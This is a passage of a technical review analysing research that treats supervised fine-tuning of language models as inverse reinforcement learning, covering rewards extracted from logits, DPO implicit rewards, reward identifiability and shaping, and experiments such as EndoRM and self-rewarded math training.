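| "Canberra" | "Canberra" | 2 | 3.09 | −0.41 | −1.09 |
| | End of sequence | 3 | 0 | −0.09 | 3.00 |
| "Sydney" | "Sydney" | 1 | 1.10 | −1.41 | −0.10 |
| | End of sequence | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | 0 |

"Canberra" has a lower reward than "Sydney" even though the model prefers it. The formula subtracts the soft value of the next state, and this depends on the overall level of the logits there, which SFT does not control. The complete answers come out in the expected order, with totals of 1.91 and −0.10. The intermediate values cancel in these totals, leaving

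Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

The reward ranks complete responses to a prompt by their log-probability. Unlike DPO's implicit reward, it is always highest for the model's most likely response, and it tends to be lower for longer responses.

### How far the proofs reach

Li, Xu and colleagues named this quantity the endogenous reward in June 2025. Their first proposition is that the logits of any model trained by next-token prediction solve the IRL problem above. The next-token prediction and IRL objectives are the same function of the logits, so the proof is short. The longer derivation in their appendix is also sound. The two objectives are identical throughout training, so each SFT step is also a step on the IRL objective.

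The trained logits do not exactly maximize the likelihood of the training data. Most long passages appear only once in the data, with a single continuation. The likelihood keeps rising as that continuation's logit grows, so no finite logits reach the maximum. DPO has the same problem when preference labels are unanimous. In both cases, the size of the reward depends partly on when training stops.

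The proposition also places no conditions on the quality of the data. A model trained on random strings would have an endogenous reward that favors random strings. To draw conclusions about the expert's aims, Li, Xu and colleagues also assume that the expert's policy is optimal for some true reward plus the entropy bonus. They then prove that the preference probabilities from the extracted reward differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the response and ε is the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any text.

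Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so with α = 1 and 200 tokens, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01. The maximum also covers texts unlike any demonstration, where a model's errors are probably largest.

Their second theorem bounds how far a policy's expected true reward can fall below the expert's. Under the same assumptions, the bound is of order H²ε for the SFT model and of order Hε for a policy that maximizes the extracted reward through reinforcement learning. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning removes the compounding errors of imitation, but a smaller upper bound does not prove that the second policy is better.

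The extracted reward of a response is its log-probability plus a constant, so the policy that maximizes it always outputs the most probable response. In the example with two answers, it would answer "yes" every time. If training keeps the entropy bonus from which the reward was derived, the optimal policy is the SFT model, which answers "yes" 80% of the time, so training changes nothing. The theorem's shortfall also excludes the bonus. With the bonus included, the SFT model's shortfall is α times the KL divergence of its responses from the expert's, which is at most αHε and so already linear in H. The advantage in the theorem therefore depends on scoring policies by a different objective from the one the expert is assumed to maximize.

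*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, October 2025) contains a similar result. Its Proposition 1 states that SFT is equivalent to IQ-Learn when IQ-Learn is applied to text without discounting or a reward regularizer. The final step is correct, but an earlier step in the appendix removes the policy's expected reward from the objective by assuming that the policy already matches the expert, which is true only at the solution. The argument from the soft value of the prompt works for every reward and does not need this assumption.

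The larger problem is their Theorem 2, which says that the reward is at least as stable as the policy:

‖ r̂(π) − r* ‖ ≤ (1/μ) · ‖ ρ_π − ρ_E ‖

Here r̂(π) is the reward that best separates the expert from a policy π, and r* is the reward at the solution of the IRL problem. The theorem requires ψ to be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least μ > 0 everywhere. Proposition 1 holds only without ψ, so SFT corresponds to μ = 0, where the bound is infinite.

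The proof also assumes that the policy matches the expert exactly at the solution, which a strongly convex penalty generally prevents. For example, if ψ is half the sum of the squared rewards for "yes" and "no", then μ = 1 and the solution has rewards of about 0.20 and −0.20. The policy says "yes" about 60% of the time, while the expert says it 80% of the time. An exact match would require r* to be zero for both answers, but the optimal policy for that reward says "yes" only half the time.

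The inequality becomes correct if the expert's occupancy measure is replaced with that of the policy at the solution. But the corrected inequality applies to r̂(π), whereas Li, Vu and colleagues take their reward from the SFT model's log-probabilities. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a reward extracted after SFT is more reliable than the model it came from.

### Total variation and the missing penalty

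Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, start from a divergence between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures. They also replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, because a preference for randomness across the whole vocabulary could damage the base model's command of language:

min over π: D_f(ρ_π, ρ_E) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

An f-divergence can be written as a maximization over functions, with the convex conjugate f* of f in the objective. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, used this approach to show that any f-divergence can serve for training networks that generate samples. In Wang, Cheng and colleagues' version, the function is the negative of a reward, and the problem becomes

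max over r: E_E[ −f*(−r) ] − E[ V(s_1) ]

V(s_1) is now the highest attainable value of the reward minus the KL penalty. They choose total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and obtain the conjugate f*(t) = t. The first term is then the expert's average reward. Substituting DPO's formula for the reward gives β times the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, plus terms that they treat as constant.

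Total variation corresponds to f(u) = ½|u − 1|, and its conjugate is the largest value of ut − f(u) over u ≥ 0. For t between −½ and ½, the maximum is at u = 1 and equals t. For larger t, the expression grows without limit as u increases, so the conjugate is infinite. For t below −½, the conjugate stays at −½. The reward therefore can't be lower than −½, and raising it above ½ brings no benefit. Wang, Cheng and colleagues include the restriction on the domain in their general derivation but drop it in the step that produces SFT.

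The restriction can change the learned policy. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability and β is 1. With total variation, the reward gap cannot usefully exceed 1, so the policy gives "yes" a probability of 73%, whereas SFT would reach the expert's 80%. At β = 0.1, matching the expert requires a gap of only 0.14, so the two methods agree.

A conjugate equal to t for every t belongs to a different f, one that is zero at u = 1 and infinite everywhere else. This f again requires the policy to match the expert exactly. SFT is still a special case of reward learning, but that result does not come from total variation. Without the bounds, the argument is the same one that both groups led by Li use, except that a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus.

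This also explains the second conclusion, that the KL penalty has no effect in SFT. If the policy must equal the expert, the penalty cannot change the solution. The reference model's log-probabilities appear in the objective, but they are constant with respect to the policy and contribute nothing to the gradient.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues proposed a lower learning rate during SFT as a substitute for the penalty. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraChat-200K, a set of demonstration dialogues, and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback. The usual SFT learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵. The lower rates were 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral. They also tried losses derived from two other divergences, Pearson χ² and squared Hellinger, in which the reference model does affect the gradient. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

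| SFT method | Llama after SFT | Llama after DPO | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 5.8% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| Lower learning rate | 6.3% | 19.4% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Pearson χ² | 5.1% | 20.1% | 6.2% | 23.1% |
| Squared Hellinger | 4.8% | 19.6% | 6.5% | 23.6% |

The lower rate helped much more after DPO than before it. With SimPO instead of DPO, Llama's win rate rose from 23.5% to 28.5%. But the Mistral model trained with SimPO dropped from 22.6% to 14.9% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of chat responses.

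The two alternative losses produced weaker SFT models that became slightly better DPO models, so performance after SFT doesn't reliably predict which checkpoint is best for preference training. A lower learning rate may help for reasons unrelated to the KL penalty, such as less overfitting. Adding an explicit KL penalty to SFT would test the KL explanation more directly. Losses based on the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences were numerically unstable, with values as high as 60 million.

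SFT and DPO both learn rewards of the same form, but Wang, Cheng and colleagues got poor results in all the settings they tried when training on both objectives together. They also alternated between the two, with four stages of each. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate reached 8.1%, 11.9% and 13.3% after the first three DPO stages, but each following SFT stage brought it back to about 5%, and the last DPO stage did not raise it again. Demonstrations and preferences can evidently favor different responses even when the rewards learned from them have the same form.

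### Adding a penalty on the reward

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived an objective that keeps the regularizer. They use the χ² divergence, whose conjugate is t + t²/4. This is finite for every t, so the reward needs no bounds. The linear part leads to the log-likelihood as before, and the quadratic part adds a penalty on the squared reward. After rescaling, the loss is

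L = E_E[ λ · ( v(s_t) + log π(a_t | s_t) − γ v(s_{t+1}) )² − log π(a_t | s_t) ]

where v(s) is the soft value, computed from the logits, and γ is the discount factor. Since v(s) + log π(a | s) is the logit of token a, the expression in parentheses is the extracted reward up to a scale factor. Reinforcement learning researchers call a difference of this kind between successive value estimates a temporal-difference error. Setting λ to zero gives plain SFT.

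The penalty determines the absolute values of the rewards, whereas SFT determines only the gap between them. In the example with two answers, SFT sets this gap to 1.39, so rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit as well as 6.39 and 5. With λ = 0.1, the loss has a single minimum, at rewards of 0.23 for "yes" and −0.93 for "no", which average zero over the expert's answers. The penalty also shrinks the gap to 1.17, so the policy answers "yes" 76% of the time and is more varied than the expert.

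In longer responses, the value of the next state cancels out of the SFT loss, so SFT does not constrain it. The penalty in the regularized loss requires the value after each token to be consistent with the value before it and with the token's probability. The level of the logits therefore carries information that the softmax alone would discard. This information depends on the chosen penalty as well as the expert, because a different divergence would give different rewards from the same demonstrations.

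Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The tasks included summarization, English-to-German translation and GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores how much a model's outputs resemble one another. With T5, the regularized loss improved task performance slightly over SFT, most clearly in mathematics, and increased diversity more. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT worked less well, because larger bonuses sharply reduced performance.

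The PaLM 2 model also did better on all three of its tasks, mainly when sampling at low temperature, which favors likely tokens. At lower accuracies, SFT sometimes combined accuracy and diversity better. On the smallest subset of a news summarization dataset, SFT overfitted and performed worse as training continued, while training with the regularized loss did not.

The loss uses only the demonstrations, so it adds little to the training time of small models. An update took 196 milliseconds for the smallest T5 model, compared with 189 for SFT, and 1,355 milliseconds for the largest, compared with 1,031. GAIL required more computation and was less stable. With T5, it had to start from a model already trained with SFT, and with PaLM 2, it was very hard to keep stable.

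Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried mixing in responses sampled from the policy during training. This made outputs more diverse but barely improved performance on GSM8k. They suggest the benefit is limited because a language model can only append tokens, so it cannot undo a wrong one the way a robot can learn to return to its path after a mistake. The sampled responses did make the extracted rewards more informative about task performance.

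Other researchers had connected SFT with IRL before the three proofs of 2025, including Hao Sun in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Jiaxiang Li and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) and showed that SPIN, a method that trains a model to favor demonstrations over its own earlier responses, is a special case of IRL. Their analysis compares the policy with the expert over whole responses, as Li, Vu and colleagues point out, so it does not assign a reward to each token. Because SPIN contrasts demonstrations with the model's own responses, it trains the model on examples of what to avoid, which plain SFT does not.

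## Why many different rewards fit the same model

Computing a reward from a model's probabilities also requires a value for each prompt, a coefficient β, a reference model and, for token rewards, a value for every unfinished response. Changing any of these gives a different reward for which the same model is optimal. How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used.

### A separate zero for every prompt

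DPO leaves out the prompt offset, the part of the reward that is the same for every response to a prompt, so its implicit rewards can put answers to different questions in the wrong order. Suppose an explicit reward model scores two answers to a cooking question and two to a legal question. The reference model considers both answers to each question equally likely, β is 1, and DPO reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly:

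| Answer | Score | Trained probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, better | 3 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Cooking, worse | 1 | 0.12 | −1.43 |
| Legal, better | −4 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Legal, worse | −8 | 0.02 | −3.33 |

The better legal answer scores 7 points lower than the better cooking answer, but its implicit reward is higher because it outscores the only other answer to the same question by a wider margin.

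The reward computed from an SFT model's logits has the same problem. Adding 5 to every logit at the end of the prompt raises the reward of every response by 5 without changing any of the probabilities. The problem is easier to overlook here because the reward includes the soft value of the prompt, which can be mistaken for an estimate of how well the model can answer.

Comparisons between answers to different questions would remove most of this freedom. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. If labelers compare complete episodes from any starting states, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the offset must be the same for every starting state. DPO cannot use comparisons across prompts, because its partition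 functions cancel only when both responses share a prompt.

### The scale

In the example with responses A, B and C, the same two models predict that labelers prefer B to A 53% of the time at β = 0.1 and 80% of the time at β = 1. The models therefore fit both labelers who were nearly indifferent and labelers who clearly favored B.

Someone who doesn't know β could estimate it from new labels by choosing the value whose predicted percentages best match the labelers' choices. This works only because labelers are inconsistent. If they always chose the response with the higher reward, rewards of 1 and 2 would produce the same labels as rewards of 10 and 20. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons never determine the scale of the rewards, whereas comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise do if the noise level is known. The result depends on the exact form of the noise. It also requires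 enough repeated labels to measure each percentage, which preference datasets with one label per pair don't have.

### The choice of reference model

Replacing the reference model can change the order of the rewards as well as their size. The following table keeps the trained model fixed and computes its implicit reward at β = 0.1 relative to three references:

| Response | Trained probability | Reward, original reference (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | Reward, new reference (0.10, 0.70, 0.20) | Reward, uniform reference |
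|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | −0.069 | 0.092 | −0.029 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.069 | −0.015 | 0.059 |
| C | 0.15 | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.080 |

Response A ranks worst relative to the original reference but best relative to the new one, because its probability is 0.10 under the new reference and 0.25 under the trained model. With the uniform reference, the responses rank by their trained probabilities, as they do under the SFT reward.

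With a free choice of reference, any reward at all will fit. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for π_ref instead of r gives

π_ref(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp( −r(x, y)/β )

For example, a reference with probabilities of 0.28, 0.66 and 0.06 makes C the best response.

The KL-regularized objective shows where this freedom comes from. Its penalty contains β log π_ref, which we can move into the reward:

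E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) ] + β H(π)

The trained model's probabilities determine the sum r + β log π_ref, up to an offset that depends only on the prompt. Separating the reward r from the β log π_ref term requires knowing π_ref, the model that training started from. Rafailov and colleagues therefore state their representation theorem for a given reference model.

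A developer may publish only the final model, or a model with several earlier stages, each of which could serve as the reference. For a model that went through SFT and then DPO, the log-ratio to the pre-trained model is the sum of two others:

log( π / π_pre ) = log( π / π_SFT ) + log( π_SFT / π_pre )

The first term on the right reflects only the preference training, and the second only the demonstrations. A response that SFT made much more likely and DPO made slightly less likely has a positive reward relative to the pre-trained model and a negative one relative to the SFT model. Both rewards are correct, but only the one relative to the pre-trained model includes the effect of SFT.

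### Moving reward between tokens

Token rewards have a further freedom, which we can see in the model that answers "Canberra" or "Sydney". Suppose we add 2 to every logit in the state after "Canberra", where the model chooses its second token. Softmax ignores the change, so the model writes exactly the same text with the same probabilities. The rewards extracted from the logits at α = 1 do change:

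| Token | Original logit | Original reward | New logit | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 2 | −1.09 | 2 | −3.09 |
| End of sequence | 3 | 3.00 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Whole answer | | 1.91 | | 1.91 |

The first token's reward falls by 2, the second's rises by 2, and the total stays the same. If we subtract 2 from those logits instead, the reward for "Canberra" becomes 0.91, which is higher than the −0.10 for "Sydney". In the original model, "Canberra", the correct city, had the lower reward. The constant changes which word has the higher reward, even though it doesn't affect any text.

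SFT does not fix this constant, because the gradient of its loss with respect to the logits in any state sums to zero. The logits' overall level comes from the network's initialization and from side effects of updates made for other reasons.

This is an instance of reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell studied it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) because designers of reinforcement learning systems often add bonuses to speed up learning. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on the paper give an example in which an agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 at a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal, moving forward and then back gives the agent 2 − 1 = 1 point, so it does best by going back and forth forever. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist with a similar bonus learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

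The remedy is to assign a potential Φ to every state and add only differences in potential:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving back now loses the bonus that moving forward earned. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such additions never change the optimal policy. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the decision process, no other change to the reward except rescaling is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. In the "Canberra" example, γ is 1, and the potential is −2 after "Canberra" and zero elsewhere.

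Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of state s and from the Q-value of every action in that state. This leaves a token's advantage, and therefore its log-ratio, unchanged.

According to Klassen's slides, using the optimal value function as the potential would make learning easy, because the value of every state would then be zero. An agent could choose well from the immediate reward alone. DPO's log-ratio is exactly this shaped reward, with soft values in place of ordinary ones. That makes it convenient for training a policy, but it no longer shows which tokens earned the original reward.

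### What would determine the reward

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and calls the size of this set degeneracy. It proposes choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This heuristic excludes the always-zero reward, but the reward it selects may not be the agent's actual reward.

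An entropy bonus or KL penalty narrows the possibilities, because the policy's probabilities then also show by how much one action is better than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, determine exactly what remains. For a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, one can choose any value function v, and exactly one reward then fits both. Without randomness in the transitions it is

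r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ v(s′)

Many rewards fit the same policy because a policy contains fewer independent numbers than a reward. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so one number per state is missing. For Llama 3, the probabilities after any given text determine all but one of about 128,000 numbers, one for each possible next token. A 200-token response passes through 200 states, so its token rewards involve 200 missing numbers. One is the prompt offset, and the other 199 shift reward between tokens.

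Observing the same agent under different conditions can resolve this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be determined up to a single constant from two policies for it, if their discount factors or transitions differ in a suitable way. In text generation the transitions cannot differ, since choosing a token always appends it to the text, but the discount factor could.

Suppose a developer trained two models to optimality on the same token rewards, one with γ = 1 and one with γ = 0.9. The reward for ending the response in state s does not depend on any later state, so comparing how likely the two models are to stop there gives the difference between their soft values, V₁(s) − V₂(s). If we already know this difference for the preceding state, comparing how likely the models are to write the token that leads from it to s gives V₁(s) − 0.9·V₂(s). Together, these two quantities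 determine V₁(s) and V₂(s).

The method fails only for the prompt, because no earlier token leads to it, so each prompt's offset remains undetermined. Cao and colleagues make a similar argument about a starting state that the agent never revisits, where adding a constant to all of that state's rewards changes no decision. The method also needs two exactly optimal models, which developers have little reason to train.

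Other kinds of labels could help too. According to Skalse and colleagues, if the noise is Bradley–Terry, comparisons between fragments of episodes, including single steps and empty fragments, determine the reward of every possible step. For text, labelers would have to compare the reward of writing "Sydney" with that of writing nothing, while ignoring how the sentence is likely to continue. But people asked to judge an unfinished answer will probably judge how good the finished answer is likely to be, which again mixes rewards with values.

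### Which uses need more than a ranking

Li, Xu and colleagues, who proposed the reward extracted from SFT models, concede that one could not determine the expert's true reward even with complete knowledge of the expert's policy. They argue, however, that people build reward models mainly to compare responses to the same prompt. Prompt offsets and shaping both cancel in such comparisons.

This is a good reply for many purposes. Skalse and colleagues make it precise by treating both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. An ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in use. The following table applies this test to several uses of an implicit reward, assuming that the reference model is the right one:

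| Use | Depends on the prompt offset | Depends on the scale | Depends on the shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among responses to one prompt | No | No | No |
| Training a new policy on whole-response rewards with a KL penalty | No | Yes | No |
| Adding the reward to a second reward | No | Yes | No |
| Keeping the best tenth of a dataset with many prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Finding which tokens earned the reward | Yes, for the first token | No | Yes |

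The scale is a mild problem in training, because a developer can try several values of β for the new policy and keep the one that works best. The dataset filter is more prone to error. In the cooking and legal example, it would rank the better legal answer above the better cooking answer, which reverses the order of the reward model's scores.

Every row, including the first, depends on the reference. Li, Vu and colleagues use a checkpoint from halfway through SFT as the baseline for their token rewards. Their scores therefore measure what the model learned in the second half of training, and using a different checkpoint could change how two responses to the same prompt rank.

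Predicting behavior in a new situation requires more than any of these uses. Cao and colleagues regard it as the main reason to identify a reward, since a policy already describes what an agent does in its current environment. But Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be almost arbitrary wherever the transitions differ from those in training. Their proof uses rewards that depend on the next state, because several such rewards can have the same average under the old transitions but different averages under the new ones.

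This theorem matters little for plain text generation, because the transitions never change. It matters more for a model that calls a search engine, because the search results become part of the text and the model does not choose them. If the search engine changes, a reward that fitted the model's old behavior perfectly may be little help in judging which new behavior would be good.

### When the model may not be optimal

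The theorems so far assume that the agent optimizes its reward in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

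If the expert answers "yes" 80% of the time and the entropy bonus has α = 1, the reward for "yes" must be 1.39 higher than the reward for "no". If the planner instead picks the better answer 80% of the time, however much better it is, any positive gap fits, whether 0.001 or 1,000. If the planner picks the worse answer 80% of the time, "no" must have the higher reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward and any policy, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, because there can also be a planner that fits the same reward to the new behavior.

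Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a reward and planner by the length of the shortest program that describes them. Since running the planner on the reward produces the policy, no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. They then give three pairs that are hardly more complex than the policy:

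- a planner that ignores its reward and always follows the policy, with a reward of zero
- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else

A preference for simplicity therefore favors explanations that contain no information about what the person wants. It also fails to distinguish a correct explanation from its opposite, because if we reverse the sign of the true reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behavior is the same and the program is only slightly longer.

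These results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. They conjecture that a sensible account of human preferences is much more complex than these three pairs, and they support this with examples. In one study, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human planning would have to include the size of every such effect.

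The second pair is close to the reward that researchers extract from language models. If the reward of a token is its log-probability, every soft value is zero, and an agent that cares only about the next token behaves the same as one that plans ahead. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods implicitly assume a short-sighted agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Someone inspecting a language model can replace some of these assumptions with facts, because a training record may give the loss, β and the reference model. But the record doesn't show how far the network fell short of the optimum. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues with responses D, E and F, the probabilities of the model trained mostly on comparisons of D with F fit two descriptions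 equally well. The model is a perfect optimizer of its implicit reward, which ranks E last, and a poor optimizer of the true reward, which ranks E first.

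## Extracting a reward from an imitation-trained model and training on it

The two groups that proved in 2025 that SFT is a form of IRL both used the resulting reward. Li, Xu and colleagues read it from a model's logits, used it to choose between responses, and trained a model on it. Li, Vu and colleagues trained on the difference between two checkpoints of one SFT run. Both groups report improvements without collecting preference labels. How much of the improvement comes from the extracted reward depends on the details of their methods and on the models they started from.

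### Scoring a response from the logits

Computing the endogenous reward of an existing response takes one pass through the network:

1. Give the model the prompt followed by the response, and record the logits at every position.
2. Compute the soft value at each position, α log Σ exp(logit/α).
3. For each token of the response, take its logit and subtract the soft value of the next state. After the last token, this value is zero.
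4. Add up the results.

The sum is α times the response's log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so one could compare responses to the same prompt without computing the soft values.

Ranking by log-probability favors short responses. A log-probability is never positive, so each additional token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Suppose one answer has 5 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The log-probabilities add up to −3.5 for the short answer and −5.3 for the long one, so the short answer ranks higher even though each of its tokens is less probable.

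In their experiments, Li, Xu and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by a weight that shrinks with its position, instead of using the plain sum. On RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs for testing reward models, the weight falls by 7% per token until it reaches a floor of 0.03 at the 50th token. In the other experiments it falls by 5% per token with no floor, so the 100th token has less than 1% of the first token's weight. They say they do this because early tokens influence later ones, but the weights also remove much of the length bias. With the 5% discount, the weighted log-probabilities in the example sum to −3.1 for the short answer and −1.9 for the long one, which reverses their order.

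The theory does not cover one side effect of the discount. The soft values of intermediate states cancel only if all tokens have the same weight, so with a discount, part of each value remains in the score. SFT leaves these values undetermined. In the earlier example, adding 2 to every logit after "Canberra" changed no probabilities and left the answer's total reward at 1.91. With a discount of 7%, the same change lowers the total from 1.70 to 1.56. The score that the group tested is therefore related to both the log-probability and the reward in their theorems, but is not the same as either.

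### Accuracy on preference pairs

Li, Xu and colleagues call the resulting scorer EndoRM and applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. The hard pairs in RM-Bench set a plainly written good response against a more elaborately presented bad one. The table compares EndoRM's reward accuracy with that of two explicit reward models and a generative verifier, which asks the same Qwen model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "yes":

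| Scorer | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 87.5% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Generative verifier | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 57.8% | 64.6% |

Skywork's 70.1% is the best overall result among the trained reward models in the comparison. EndoRM's lead of 0.1 points is too small to be meaningful, and the discount chosen for this benchmark could easily account for it. The published figures are also inconsistent. For the trained reward models, the average over the four subjects matches the overall score, but EndoRM's average is 71.5%, which is higher than its overall score. It is safer to conclude that EndoRM roughly equals these reward models overall, with a large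 advantage in chat and a small disadvantage in mathematics and code. On hard pairs it does no better than guessing, as expected if the likelihood of a text depends heavily on its style.

A tie with reward models that required large preference datasets would still be impressive if EndoRM had used none. However, according to the Qwen2.5 technical report, Alibaba's developers trained the Instruct models with SFT, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning against a reward model. If preference training reached its optimum, the log-probabilities of the final model would be

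log π(y | x) = log π_SFT(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

where r is the reward that the developers learned from preferences. Anyone who ranks responses by log π is then partly ranking them by r. The proof that logits solve the IRL problem applies to models trained by next-token prediction alone, which this model was not. The RM-Bench result therefore doesn't show that imitation is enough to produce a good reward. Scoring the same pairs with the pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B, or with a checkpoint from before the preference training, would be a direct test.

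Li, Xu and colleagues point out that the generative verifier is a special case of their framework, in which the question about quality is part of the prompt and "yes" is the whole response. Their theory therefore justifies both methods equally and cannot explain why EndoRM scores 5.6 points higher. The verifier's 36.8% on code is also suspicious, since guessing would give 50%. Another baseline, which asks the model for a whole-number score from 1 to 10, got only 15.5% on code. Two responses often receive the same score, and the evaluation probably counted such ties as errors. If so, part of EndoRM's lead over these baselines comes from having a score fine enough to avoid ties.

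EndoRM's scores depend strongly on the instructions in the prompt. The researchers used a dataset with separate preferences for academia, business, literature and art, and entertainment. They put a description of one field in the system prompt and tested the scorer on all four. Each version did best in its own field. EndoRM agreed with 76.9% of the academic preferences when given the academic prompt, but only 30.4% when given the entertainment prompt.

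The group sees this as a sign that users could adjust the reward without retraining, but there may be a simpler explanation. If the preferred responses in each field were written under a similar description of that field, a language model would assign them higher probability under that description regardless of their quality. In either case, the model has a different endogenous reward for every system prompt.

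### Training a model on its own log-probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues then used the reward for reinforcement learning. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pre-trained with an emphasis on mathematics, and froze one copy to compute rewards. A second copy wrote solutions to problems from the MATH dataset and learned from the scores of the first. No step compared a solution with the correct answer. Accuracy nevertheless rose on all five benchmarks:

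| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0% | 20.4% |
| AMC | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| Minerva | 12.1% | 22.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| Average | 33.0% | 38.8% |

The group presents this as support for their theorem about compounding errors. With the constants from the proofs, the bound on the shortfall from the expert's reward is about 0.7·H(H + 1)·ε for the original model and 2αHε for the retrained one, where ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For H = 200 tokens, α = 1 and ε = 0.001, these bounds are 28 and 0.4. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per token, so the highest possible total is 200.

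But no language model is that accurate on every token in every context. If the expert makes a certain typing error once in a billion times and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, ε is at least 6.9. The better of the two bounds is then about 2,760, which is uninformative because it is far more than the highest possible reward. Errors on such rare tokens hardly affect the text a model writes, but the theorem gives them the same weight as errors on common ones.

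A more useful way to understand the training is to calculate what it does to the policy. Suppose that the reward is the plain log-probability under the original model π̂ and that the KL penalty also refers to π̂. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π̂(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

This shifts probability toward responses that were already likely. If the original model answers "yes" 80% of the time and β is 1, the new model answers "yes" 94% of the time. With the group's KL coefficient of 0.01, the exponent would be 101, and a fully trained policy would almost always write the single most probable response. In practice, the discount complicates this and training normally stops long before the optimum, but the policy still moves toward the more likely responses.

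This kind of sharpening helps when the model's most probable response is better than a typical sample. The group's published example solutions are consistent with this. Before training, the model drifted from a cubic equation into Python code with an invented output, and afterward it gave a short, clear solution. Sampling at a lower temperature or always choosing the most likely next token can sometimes give a similar benefit without training. The evaluation used a temperature of 0.6 before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a lower temperature alone would have achieved.

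Sharpening can also do harm. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, in three wordings with a probability of 20% each, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always in the same wording. The wrong response is the most probable one, so training with β = 1 would reduce the share of correct answers from 60% to 43%. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a model rewarding itself will amplify its own biases and factual errors, and suggest occasional corrections from people or automatic rules.

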